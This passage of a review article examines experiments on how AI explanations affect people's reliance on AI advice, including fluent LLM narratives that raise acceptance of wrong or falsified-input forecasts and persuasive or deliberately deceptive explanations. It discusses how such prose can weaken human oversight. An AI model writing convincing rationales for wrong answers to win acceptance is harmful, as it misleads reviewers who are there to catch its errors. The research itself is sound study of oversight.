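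Most of that gain came from people who saw the 63% label. After reading the counterfactuals, they reportedly followed an average of 3.48 of the four predictions and made 2.84 correct decisions. Those figures can't both be right, because only two of the predictions were correct. The group could average at most 2 correct decisions from following and 0.52 from overriding, or 2.52 in total. The figures would be barely compatible if Chae and colleagues had swapped this group's rates of following before and after the explanation, but that is a guess. The study also had no group that decided twice without an explanation, so some of the improvement may have come from deciding a second time.

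*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on people who would use them. The 16 participants worked at a hospital, and 12 were ward managers or assistant managers who regularly planned shifts. The system suggested six changes to a shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off, and participants accepted or declined each one. They did this once with explanations and once without. The explanations were very short and mostly stated what a change was for, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

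The researchers coded 49 comments from participants about the explanations, of which 32 were positive and four were negative. Several people said that the reasons made them more willing to act on the advice. But participants accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, and their confidence was practically the same. Despite the positive comments, their questionnaire scores for trust, user experience and explainability did not differ significantly either.

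Eye-tracking glasses showed that the explanations attracted attention. The average share of viewing time that participants spent on the advice and its explanations rose from about 19% to 24%, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 73% to 65%. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that people used the explanations as reassurance instead of checking the plan themselves, much as they might with a placebic explanation.

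That is plausible, but simpler explanations are possible. More text takes longer to read, and a planner who already knows that a change is meant to fix overstaffing may need less time to find the relevant shift. The researchers also counted how many suggestions people accepted but did not score whether each one was good, and 16 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect on acceptance.

### Highly rated narratives

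Language models can now turn the output of technical explanation methods into fluent prose, and these narratives get high ratings. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the narratives also help with decisions, using a method that had scored between 4 and 5 out of 5 for qualities such as coherence and plausibility. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote narratives about a simpler model's weekly forecasts of one household's electricity use.

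No people took part in the tests. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 acted as the readers, and language models had also given the narratives their high scores. The two models made 2,730 judgments in five experiments, covering 60 weeks of forecasts. In every row of the table, they could also see the technical data that the narratives described.

| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
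| Judge how far off a forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how changed inputs would affect a forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Study five examples, then judge a new forecast | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Say whether a forecast is reliable | 62.5% | 56.7% |

None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. For the last task, Lukassen and colleagues falsified the inputs of half the forecasts, for example by making recent electricity use look unusually low in winter. The narratives faithfully described how the forecasting model had used these inputs, but presented the inputs as if they made sense. The models flagged 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable without a narrative and 15% with one.

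The results suggest that the narratives mainly made the models more willing to accept any forecast, although the researchers say that the narratives reduced the models' ability to detect unreliable ones. The models accepted 98.3% of the sound forecasts with a narrative and 95.0% without. If calling a forecast reliable counts as following it, their ability to tell sound forecasts from unreliable ones (d′) was about 1.08 with narratives and 1.12 without. These estimates are rough because the models accepted nearly all the sound forecasts. Being more willing to accept any forecast would still be dangerous in a system whose reviewers are there to catch failures.

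The second experiment included a placebo, a narrative about a different week. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 with no narrative, 3.90 with the wrong one and 3.95 with the right one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that having any text raised confidence, regardless of its content. The evidence for this is thin, because the increase with the wrong narrative was only borderline significant (p = 0.051), and in the first experiment adding a narrative to the same technical data did not significantly raise confidence. The researchers suspect that fluent, well-structured prose makes a forecast seem credible, but they did not compare fluent narratives with clumsy ones.

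The results are limited evidence about people because the readers were language models. A model that reports a confidence of 4 may have nothing like a person's feeling of being sure. Thousands of judgments from two models are also weak evidence of how much readers differ. Lukassen and colleagues cite evidence that language models can reproduce people's broad ratings of explanations but are less reliable at checking numbers, which made up much of these tasks. They think it plausible that fluent text would mislead people even more, but testing that would require human readers.

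## Convincing explanations and the acceptance of wrong advice

When Lukassen and colleagues gave narratives to their language-model judges, the judges accepted more forecasts, including those based on falsified inputs. People sometimes respond to explanations in the same way. A common account is that readers take a coherent rationale as evidence that the answer is right, so they examine the case itself less carefully and follow the advice more often, whether or not it is correct.

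A coherent explanation is much weaker evidence that an answer is right when it comes from a language model than when it comes from a person. A colleague who can give clear reasons for a diagnosis has usually thought about it, while one who is guessing tends to falter. But a language model can write fluent reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

Researchers can find out whether explanations increase false acceptance more easily than they can find out why. The number of wrong answers people accept doesn't show whether they stopped checking, because someone who studies the case carefully and is then persuaded also accepts the wrong answer.

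### Plain and persuasive narratives

The student-grades experiment by Marusich and colleagues is a large and fairly direct test. The researchers recruited 320 people online and put 40 in each of eight groups. Four groups predicted whether students would pass a class, and the other four used census records to predict whether a person earned more than a certain income. For each task, one group saw only GPT-4o's advice, while the other three also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive ("propaganda") narrative. GPT-4o was right about roughly two thirds of the students and three quarters of the people in the census.

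The researchers used only cases where GPT-4o gave the same answer in all three styles, so the groups read different arguments for the same predictions. The text appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, and participants could answer only once it was complete. Each made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

Marusich and colleagues preregistered the hypotheses that more persuasive narratives would make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately, and that people's confidence would match their accuracy less well. The results did not support these hypotheses. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays (p = 0.44), and there was no sign that explanations changed how well confidence matched accuracy.

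The display affected how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03), but this did not rise steadily with persuasiveness. People followed the AI significantly more often than with advice alone only when they saw the neutral narratives (p = 0.03). The increase for the mildly persuasive narratives was close to significant (p < 0.09), and people followed the AI less often with the extreme ones.

Marusich and colleagues suggest that people may not have found the extreme narratives convincing. These narratives used exaggerated and manipulative language, and readers who notice such language may discount it. If that is right, neutral prose is riskier because nothing in it puts readers on guard. But the significance tests reported for narratives compare them only with bare advice, so the drop from neutral to extreme narratives may be due to chance.

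An exploratory analysis, separate from the planned tests, found that much of the increase in how often people followed the advice came from cases where the prediction was wrong. Without an explanation, people followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones. Narratives increased how often people followed wrong predictions by at least as much as they did for correct ones, as expected under the common account.

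This is also the least reliable result in the study. The researchers made the comparison only after finding that people followed the AI more often but were no more accurate, and they describe the result from a chart without testing its significance. Each person saw only about five to seven wrong predictions, so the rates are noisy.

Two other exploratory results are harder to interpret. About 30% of people given only the AI's advice or a neutral narrative were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those given a persuasive or extreme one, but this difference was not significant. People took longest to decide after reading the extreme narratives, even though the timer started only when the whole text was on the screen. This doesn't fit the idea that persuasive text simply stops people from thinking. They may have spent the extra time thinking about the narrative's claims rather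 than the student's record.

Marusich and colleagues used narratives from GPT-4o, which is now an old model. They compared these with narratives from newer models and did not expect the newer models to produce substantially different results. All of their narratives argued for the answer the model had actually given. Danry and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, found that deliberately deceptive explanations can persuade people more than honest ones, so the experiment does not test the worst case.

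Convincing explanations do not always change decisions. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Martens and colleagues (2025) in which more than 90% of general users found narrative explanations more convincing than the technical explanations they were based on. The narratives did not affect whether people's decisions agreed with the AI's.

*When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a smaller experiment by Cohen and colleagues that fits the common account better. On visual puzzles, people recovered from 16.2% of AI errors when shown a language model's explanation and 37.5% when shown the AI's stated probability, but differences between the displays narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

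### Screening proposals without an answer key

Many decisions have no answer as clear as a student's grades. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied one such decision in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects that address social problems. The 228 screeners, 72 of them experts, decided whether each of 48 entries to a 2024 competition on health equity met a minimum standard for the next round.

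GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each entry and named the criteria a failing entry did not meet. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no AI, advice alone, and advice with a narrative rationale. Screeners with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those without it.

The narratives made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing an entry or failing it on an objective criterion. When it recommended failing an entry on a subjective criterion, which calls for personal judgment, screeners followed the advice 12 percentage points more often if it came with a narrative. This fits the common account, since a screener who can't look up whether an entry is good enough has little to go on except the argument.

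A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), also reports decision quality. Across 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with GPT-4, especially when it recommended rejection. That figure combines both kinds of AI help, so it does not measure the effect of the narratives. Both groups with AI help made better decisions than unaided screeners. The narratives made screeners more likely to follow the AI's recommendations but did not further improve their decisions.

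The narratives look worse in the 2026 version. According to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), Lane and colleagues now find that bare advice improved decision quality and narratives did not, even though narratives made people follow the AI more. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a commentary from a technology firm, reports that screeners who had not seen GPT-4's recommendations agreed with them 54% of the time, compared with roughly 75% for those given either bare advice or narratives.

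Because those two rates were so similar, the narratives probably affected which recommendations people followed more than how often they followed the AI. The narratives made screeners more likely to accept advice to reject an entry, so screeners let fewer weak entries through but turned away substantially more good ones. Lane and colleagues call these rejections of good entries false negatives, but where GPT-4 had advised rejection, they are also false acceptances of its advice.

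They also report that narratives reduced "productive overrides", in which a screener correctly rejects GPT-4's recommendation. Neither Wright nor Okoone gives a rate for these overrides, so the size of the drop is unclear.

These findings depend on what counts as a good entry. Lane and colleagues stressed in the first version that such creative work has no correct answer to check against. The 2026 version uses the judgment of four human experts, so "wrong advice" means advice the panel disagreed with. That standard is reasonable for an early round, where an organisation mostly wants screeners to forward the entries its experts would want to see, but it is weaker for identifying projects that would succeed, particularly unusual ones. Lane and colleagues warned in 2025 that narratives might lead people to reject promising unconventional ideas, but four experts could also misjudge such ideas.

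The number of decisions also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Each entry received about 63 decisions, but there were only 48 entries, and GPT-4 was wrong on only some of them. If the panel disagreed with GPT-4 on a quarter of the entries, every result about false acceptance would depend on 12 entries and the narratives written about them, and a different 12 might have produced a different result.

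The evidence about why screeners followed the narratives is weaker still. In the 2025 version, screeners agreed more often with narratives that were persuasive and consistent across criteria. But the researchers did not randomly vary these qualities. A consistent case against a plainly weak entry is easy to write, and screeners would probably have rejected that entry anyway.

The first version also used mouse tracking. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on objective criteria, screeners who clicked more on its advice were more likely to override it, especially if they had narratives. These screeners may have found mistakes by looking more closely, but Lane and colleagues point out that they may instead have been looking for reasons to decide against the AI.

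### Giving up a right answer

An explanation is most clearly harmful when it leads someone to abandon a right answer. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* by asking people for an answer before and after they saw the AI's advice. Their analysis covers 283 people who predicted whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. Each person judged 15 students with advice from an AI that was right about 11 of them.

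One group received only the AI's advice. The other three also saw which facts about the student had most influenced that advice, shown as coloured highlights in the student's data, as a bar chart, or as text. When the AI's answer differed from people's first answer, they switched to the AI's answer 43% of the time.

The text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 compared with bare advice, and the bar chart multiplied them by 4.9. Highlights had no significant effect. Multiplying the odds by 6.5 would raise a 40% chance of switching to 81%, which is only about double. The estimate for text is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 21.7), and it applies to people with no previous experience of AI. For people with such experience, the researchers' model gives a factor of only about 1.8.

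The table shows how often people switched when the AI disagreed with them.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no experience of AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text, experience of AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart, experience of AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |
| All participants | 48% | 34% |

People with no AI experience who read the text gave up right answers almost as often as they corrected wrong ones. The text seems to have persuaded them without helping them judge the advice. These rates come from small subgroups, and Spillner and colleagues did not test the differences between them.

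The researchers also hid an instruction in one of the explanations to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. This is only weak evidence that most people are swayed by explanations they haven't read, because the instruction came with the easiest case, on which the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. People generally spent about half as long on the advice when it agreed with them, so they may have read more carefully when it disagreed.

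People given text explanations took about four times as long to give their final answers as people given only the advice. They evidently didn't just click through, but reading more text takes longer whether or not people think about it. Reading an explanation may also leave less time for the case itself, as happened when the nurse schedulers looked more at the advice and less at the shift plan.

This was an exploratory analysis of data that Spillner and colleagues had collected for other purposes. The groups with text and bar charts came from a second round of the study, which used a different AI of the same accuracy. The comparison with advice without explanations may therefore reflect differences between the rounds as well as the effect of the explanations.

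### Trust and responsibility

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), propose that explanations have two opposing effects. They make an AI seem transparent, which helps people notice its mistakes. But they also make it seem more competent and more responsible for the outcome, which gives people less reason to check its advice and may lead them to give up a right answer.

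In one experiment, 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. All received advice from an AI, and about half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to that advice. The AI had been right 98% of the time, so the researchers altered its inputs until it was right only half the time. Participants received no feedback on their answers.

The researchers counted how often participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one (a "bad switch") and how often they switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one. After all 12 cars, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the decisions. The researchers fitted a statistical model in which perceived transparency could affect bad switches directly or through the other two ratings.

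| Link between perceived transparency and bad switches | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through the AI's perceived responsibility | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

The coefficients can be read much like correlations adjusted for the other variables in the model. The negative direct link suggests that transparency protected people from wrong advice. The two positive links together outweigh this negative link, so people who found the AI more transparent made more bad switches overall. They also made more good switches, with a total coefficient of 0.174.

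This kind of mediation analysis is weaker evidence than a comparison between randomised groups. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations but not participants' ratings of transparency, competence and responsibility, so other differences between people could have affected both the ratings and the decisions. For example, someone who generally trusts computers might find the AI clear and competent and also follow it more often, without any of these causing the others.

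The effect could also run in the opposite direction. Participants gave their ratings after making their decisions, and a person who had just switched to the AI's answer several times might conclude that the AI must be competent. The researchers tested two alternative models, but these differed only in how trust and responsibility related to each other, and neither included an effect of decisions on ratings.

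The protective effect of transparency is especially uncertain. Before adjustment, people who found the AI more transparent made slightly more bad switches (a correlation of 0.14). The link becomes negative only after adjusting for ratings of competence and responsibility. But ratings of transparency and competence were so closely correlated (0.77) that relatively few people could have found the AI transparent but not competent. The negative link was also only just significant (p = 0.045).

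The randomised comparison supports much weaker conclusions than the model seems to. The correlation between receiving explanations and making bad switches was 0.105, or roughly 0.3 more bad switches per person over the 12 cars. With 200 people, that is not significantly different from zero. For good switches, the difference was under 0.1. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, but their correlations with trust and responsibility were about 0.1, which is also not significant.

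Matschak and colleagues may still be right about the mechanism. A stronger test would randomly vary one of the mechanism's intermediate steps, for instance by telling half the participants that they would have to justify their decisions. If perceived responsibility matters, those participants should accept fewer wrong answers.

### The case for following more

One can object that following the AI more often is good when it is usually right, even if people accept a few more mistakes. The experiments lend support to this objection. In the study by Marusich and colleagues, 70% of people who received the advice alone were no more accurate than GPT-4o, so they would have done at least as well by accepting every prediction.

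The same holds on average for the people in Spillner and colleagues' study. The reported rates imply that when the AI disagreed with people's first answers, it was right roughly 60% of the time, while their final answers were right about 55% of the time. Even the people without AI experience whom the text persuaded almost indiscriminately would have been right in about 57% of these cases.

Whether people should follow an AI more depends on how often it is right in the cases where they would otherwise override it. This rate is usually lower than its overall accuracy, because people catch some of its mistakes themselves. In the used-car study by Mishra and colleagues, the AI was right on 75% of the listings but only 69% of those where people who saw its advice without an explanation overrode it. Following a few more of its verdicts was still worthwhile.

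If people are better at spotting mistakes, the AI may be right in only half of the cases they override, and following its advice more often will not improve accuracy. This may have happened with GPT-4o's neutral narratives, or the benefit may have been too small to detect. If 70% of the additional predictions people followed had been correct, following the AI five percentage points more often would have raised accuracy by only two points.

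In the screening experiment, GPT-4's recommendations improved the screeners' decisions when presented without explanation, so the screeners had good reason to give them weight. Adding narratives to explain the recommendations removed the improvement.

The car-price experiment is a poor guide to whether following an AI helps people overall. Its participants averaged 1.0 bad switches and 0.6 good ones, so the advice did them more harm than good. With the untampered AI, which was right 98% of the time, nearly everyone would have done better to accept every answer. The balance depends on how often the AI is wrong, as in the break-even calculation for melanoma. Experiments that include many AI mistakes are better for testing whether people can catch them than for measuring whether people benefit in ordinary use.

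For an oversight role, though, catching mistakes may matter more than average accuracy. A reviewer who accepts everything catches no mistakes, and an organisation that finds this acceptable doesn't need the reviewer. If the AI's rare mistakes are too serious to let through, the organisation needs someone who will keep checking even though most checks find nothing. The business-school professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* that motivating people to keep checking becomes harder and more expensive as AI gets more reliable.

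## Poor explanations and the rejection of correct advice

A reviewer who keeps checking the AI's advice can make the opposite mistake and override correct advice. A poor explanation can lead to this if the reviewer notices that the reason given is wrong, irrelevant or suspect, infers that the answer is wrong too, and picks another one.

*Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from an odd-one-out word puzzle. The simulated AI correctly picked "flowers", but its explanation was that the other words were all colours, when the actual reason was that they were all names of flowers. Someone who notices that the explanation is wrong might also reject the right answer. Cabitza and colleagues call this the "XAI halo effect" (XAI means explainable AI), after people's tendency to let one trait of a person or thing affect how they judge the others.

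### When a bad reason is evidence of a bad answer

A bad reason is evidence of a wrong answer only if the AI gives bad reasons at a higher rate for wrong answers than for correct ones. In an invented example, an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 800 right. It gives bad reasons for 10% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones.

| | Bad reason | No bad reason | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
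| **Answer correct** | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| **Answer wrong** | 80 | 120 | 200 |

Before reading the reason, a reviewer should think an answer is 80% likely to be correct. A bad reason lowers this to 50%, because 80 of the 160 answers with bad reasons are correct. Overriding all 160 would fix 80 answers and spoil 80, so the reviewer would do better to check them closely.

Bayes' rule gives the general result. If p is the AI's accuracy, and b_C and b_W are the shares of correct and wrong answers that come with a bad reason, then after seeing a bad reason

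odds that the answer is correct = p/(1 − p) × b_C/b_W.

In the example, the odds are 4 × 1/4 = 1, or even. A reviewer who knows nothing else about the case should override a two-option answer only if the odds are below 1. If the AI is right 80% of the time, this requires bad reasons to be more than four times as common behind wrong answers as behind right ones. If it is right 95% of the time, they must be more than 19 times as common. If they were only four times as common, a badly explained answer from the more accurate AI would still be about 83% likely to be correct.

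If an explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached its answer, a bad reason means that the AI reasoned badly, which often makes the answer less reliable. But Cabitza and colleagues point out that the part of a system that produces the advice and the part that explains it typically work independently. If the explaining part makes its own mistakes, bad reasons may be about as common for correct answers as for wrong ones, in which case a bad reason is not evidence that the answer is wrong. Someone who often mistakes sound but unfamiliar reasons for bad ones will also see bad reasons behind many correct answers, so a reason that seems bad to them is weaker evidence of a wrong answer.

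### Cars that drive well and explain badly

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond to poor explanations by changing what a self-driving car said in simulated videos while keeping its driving the same. Each of 232 people watched nine short scenes, such as a pedestrian crossing the road, in three versions. In one version, the explanation was accurate ("Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road"). In another, it correctly described what the car was doing but gave the wrong reason, such as a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. In the third, both were wrong, so the car might say it was merging right for a cyclist while it was slowing down for a pedestrian.

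| | Accurate | Wrong "why" | Wrong "what" and "why" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |

All the differences between versions were highly significant. The researchers checked that the driving was good and dropped three scenes in which the car made small mistakes, such as speeding. People therefore rated the same correct driving as worse when it came with a worse explanation.

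That may have been reasonable. The car should brake for a cyclist or a pedestrian, so a wrong "why" is little reason to doubt the decision to brake. But a car that confuses the two might later misjudge something more important. A wrong "what" is more alarming, because a passenger who hears that the car is merging right can't be sure that it won't. When acting on the mistaken announcement would have caused an accident, people's confidence in the driving fell by a further 0.45 points, although their choice between relying on the car and taking control did not change significantly.

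The choice was also hypothetical, since participants were only asked whether they would prefer to rely on "an AV" (an autonomous vehicle) or drive themselves in such a situation. Most preferred to drive even when the explanation was accurate. Seeing the same scene with better and worse explanations may also have drawn more attention to the errors than a single real journey would.

In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) tested whether vague explanations could avoid this reaction by hiding the car's errors. They put 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator for three rides of about four minutes each. On one ride the explanations were vague, calling pedestrians "road users" and everything from bicycles to cars "vehicles". On the other two they were specific, which exposed the car's recognition mistakes. One of these rides had one wrong explanation out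 of 22, and the other had 12 out of 24.

After each ride, people rated on a seven-point scale how much they had felt like taking over. The average was 2.79 with vague explanations, 3.31 with specific ones that were rarely wrong, and 3.87 with specific ones that were wrong half the time. Only the difference between the lowest and highest averages was significant. People were also more anxious when half the explanations were wrong (3.93) than on either of the other rides (about 2.8). A single error made no noticeable difference to their anxiety, and they did not feel safer with vague explanations than with specific ones that were rarely wrong.

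The car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on every ride, but its driving was not identical across rides, whereas in the videos it was. Each ride followed a different route through the same simulated town, so some of the differences may come from the routes. The participants could not take over on these rides either.

Some of the errors would also have given a passenger good reason to intervene. In one, the car's explanation for moving was that the traffic light was switched off, when the light was green. Omeiza and colleagues had made sure such errors never affected the driving, but passengers could not know that. In a real car, a vague explanation might prevent a needless takeover, but it could also hide the first sign of a dangerous fault.

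### A lower opinion of the system

*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that poor explanations can lower people's opinion of a system even when they can easily see whether its answers are right. Participants saw 40 pictures of cats and dogs with labels from a simulated classifier, which was right on either 95% or 70% of them. One group saw only the labels. A second group also saw highlights on features a person would use, such as the animal's ears and snout. A third saw the labels with highlights on uninformative areas, such as background trees or a patch of fur.

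People who saw the uninformative highlights significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, which the researchers had fixed. The participants had better evidence than the highlights, because they could tell cats from dogs themselves and could have counted the classifier's mistakes.

A classifier that relies on trees might well fail on new pictures, so people would have had good reason to doubt how it would do elsewhere. It would still be just as accurate on the pictures they had already seen. The experiment measured people's opinions of the classifier, not whether they overrode it. Someone who trusts a system less may still follow its answers, particularly if they have no better answer of their own.

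### Correct advice with incorrect reasons

In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. GPT-4o provided the advice, and the researchers used only its correct answers, so anyone who made a mistake after seeing the advice had rejected correct advice. Each person judged 12 buildings with no help, with advice alone, with advice and a correct explanation, or with advice and an incorrect explanation. The incorrect explanations mentioned things visible in the picture but described features of the wrong style.

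People falsely rejected 14.0% of the advice when the explanation was incorrect and 7.5% when it was correct, a significant difference (p = 0.021). When the advice came without an explanation, they falsely rejected 12.1%, which was not significantly different from the rate with incorrect explanations (p = 0.29). The experiment therefore neither shows nor rules out that a bad explanation is worse than none. The reported test statistic implies a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so incorrect explanations could have raised false rejections by almost nine points or lowered them by about five.

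People who received incorrect explanations rejected the most advice, yet they reported slightly more trust than those who received no explanation. On a scale converted to percentages, average trust was about 49% with correct explanations, 47% with incorrect ones and 45% with no explanation.

The trust ratings also suggest that many people did not notice that the reasons were wrong. If so, some may have rejected correct advice because they believed the explanation. Participants could open a description of each style while they worked. If the features named in the explanation appeared under Art Deco, a person might sensibly choose Art Deco, even though the AI had correctly answered Art Nouveau.

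People who had seen incorrect explanations also described the three styles less accurately, which fits this account. Afterwards, everyone described the styles in their own words, and a language model graded the descriptions. Those who had seen incorrect explanations scored 54.6%, significantly lower than the 62.4% for those who had received advice without explanations. They seem to have absorbed some of the wrong reasons, but it isn't clear from the scores whether this caused any particular rejection.

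In their puzzle experiment, Cabitza and colleagues gave 19 puzzles to 22 master's students in artificial intelligence. The simulated AI was right on 13 puzzles, with good explanations for seven and misleading ones for the other six. The students' answers were significantly less accurate on the six with misleading explanations (p < 0.001), but their confidence did not differ significantly. The researchers took this as a sign that the students had not realised the explanations were misleading. That doesn't fit well with the halo effect as they define it, in which a bad explanation makes people wary of the advice.

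The researchers compared the students' answers on different puzzles, rather than on the same puzzles with different explanations, so the six with misleading explanations may have been harder. The AI's advice was correct in both sets, but a student who can't solve a puzzle is less able to recognise correct advice.

Distrusting bad explanations would also have been quite reasonable in this experiment. Only half of the AI's 12 answers with misleading explanations were correct, compared with all seven of those with good ones, so students who could recognise a misleading explanation would have had a useful warning. By contrast, the architecture experiment used only correct advice, so a bad explanation never indicated a wrong answer. That experiment can measure how often people reject correct advice, but not whether the same suspicion would help them with an AI that makes mistakes.

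In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) paired correct and incorrect explanations with both correct and wrong advice. They asked 136 people to identify birds, first alone and then with the AI's advice and explanation. This design extends the two-step method Schemmer and colleagues used to measure reliance. It lets researchers distinguish cases where people reject correct advice after a correct explanation from cases where they do so after an incorrect one. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that incorrect explanations reduced people's accuracy, but this could have happened because people rejected correct advice or because they accepted wrong advice.

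Research cited in *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that when an AI's decision was correct but its explanation was flawed, most people tried to reconcile the two before doubting the decision. They were more likely to question the decision when a visual explanation and a written one contradicted each other, probably because people can notice a contradiction without knowing which explanation is right.

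In Spillner, Ringe and colleagues' *My, my, how can I resist you?*, people judged with an AI's help whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. The AI's "bogus" explanations sounded plausible but did not reflect how it worked. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave these explanations than when it gave none. So even a plausible explanation can make people less likely to follow an AI, but this result alone does not show that they made worse decisions.

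### Reasons that look unfair

People can also become suspicious of an AI when the reason it gives seems improper. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) studied this with an AI that read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Its explanations highlighted either job-related words, such as "research" or "schools", or gendered words, such as "he" or "she". Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gendered words, because they suspected bias. These overrides were no more accurate than those made when the explanation highlighted job-related words.

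The suspicion was reasonable, because a pronoun is a poor reason to call someone a professor. An AI that relies on pronouns will make systematic mistakes, but it will also be right about many people who fit the stereotype. A reader who sees "he" highlighted next to "professor" learns something about the system but very little about whether this man is a professor, and has to go back to the biography to find out.

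Gallaga does not say whether the AI gave the same recommendations with both kinds of explanation. If the recommendations differed, that difference may have caused some of the extra overrides.

Reviewers may also care about more than accuracy. In hiring, for example, someone might refuse to approve a decision that seems to depend on gender, even if the outcome is right. That objection is legitimate, but choosing the opposite answer is a poor way to express it, because the AI will use the same words in the next case and the person in this one may end up with the wrong label. If reviewers could report the system without changing the answer, they could object to the reason and still judge the case on its merits.

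### Fewer false rejections without better judgment

People often reject correct advice even when the explanations are not deliberately poor. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people overrode a correct verdict in 20.8% of all decisions across the four displays and a wrong one in 9.7%. The two-to-one imbalance seen when advice came without an explanation was therefore also present across the whole experiment.

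Two of the displays also showed GPT-5.1's separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. The table gives each result as a share of all decisions.

| Display | Correct decisions | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 61.8% | 24.2% | 14.1% |
| With separate verdicts | 63.1% | 20.9% | 15.9% |
| With an explanation | 63.9% | 21.1% | 15.0% |
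| With both | 66.9% | 17.0% | 16.1% |

Mishra and colleagues call the share of correct decisions "appropriate reliance". It rose by about five points from the simplest display to the fullest because people rejected correct advice less often. They did not get better at spotting errors, and their acceptance of incorrect advice rose by two points.

People followed the AI 74.1% of the time with the fullest display and 64.9% with the simplest, and that difference alone would be expected to produce nearly all of the gain. With each extra percentage point of following adding half a point of accuracy, the 9.2-point difference accounts for 4.6 points.

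The researchers also used the separate verdicts to test whether people would treat a visible weakness in the AI's case as a reason to override it. They had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Agreement or disagreement among them was therefore no guide to whether the overall verdict was correct.

Revealing that the verdicts disagreed had almost no effect, and people followed about 69% of the correct advice either way. Revealing that the verdicts agreed raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong verdicts they correctly overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. Agreement and disagreement were equally uninformative, so people were right not to treat disagreement as a warning but wrong to treat agreement as confirmation.

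This is some evidence that readers are not quick to reject an answer when part of the case for it looks weak. But a disagreement between two verdicts is much less striking than a plainly wrong reason, and nobody had told the participants what a disagreement meant. Mishra and colleagues also did not record whether participants looked at the separate verdicts for each car, so some may have missed the disagreements.

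### How the evidence compares with that for false acceptance

Strong evidence, including the ten pooled datasets described earlier, shows that people often reject correct advice. The evidence that poor explanations cause this is much weaker. Poor explanations clearly make people think less of a system, but people may override advice for many other reasons, including confidence in their own first answer.

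Fewer researchers have studied whether poor explanations lead people to reject correct advice. Spitzer and colleagues sorted earlier studies by whether the advice and the explanations were correct. They list 15 studies that involved wrong advice but only three that paired correct advice with incorrect explanations. Baer and colleagues also found only three studies that directly varied whether explanations were correct (the experiments with birds, buildings and logic puzzles).

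The comparisons are also less useful. Showing that bad explanations cause false rejections requires a group that gets the same correct advice without an explanation. The architecture experiment had such a group and found no significant difference. The puzzle experiment compared bad explanations with good ones, so it can't separate the harm done by bad explanations from the help given by good ones. The evidence that explanations increase false acceptance also has problems, including few wrong answers and unplanned analyses. But it includes direct comparisons with advice alone, such as the melanoma study, in which language-model explanations significantly increased the harm when the AI was wrong.

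Part of the difference may be practical. Any imperfect AI gives some wrong answers, and a language model will readily write a convincing explanation for each. Researchers who want bad explanations for correct answers usually have to create them, and these may be easier or harder to recognize as bad than those from real systems.

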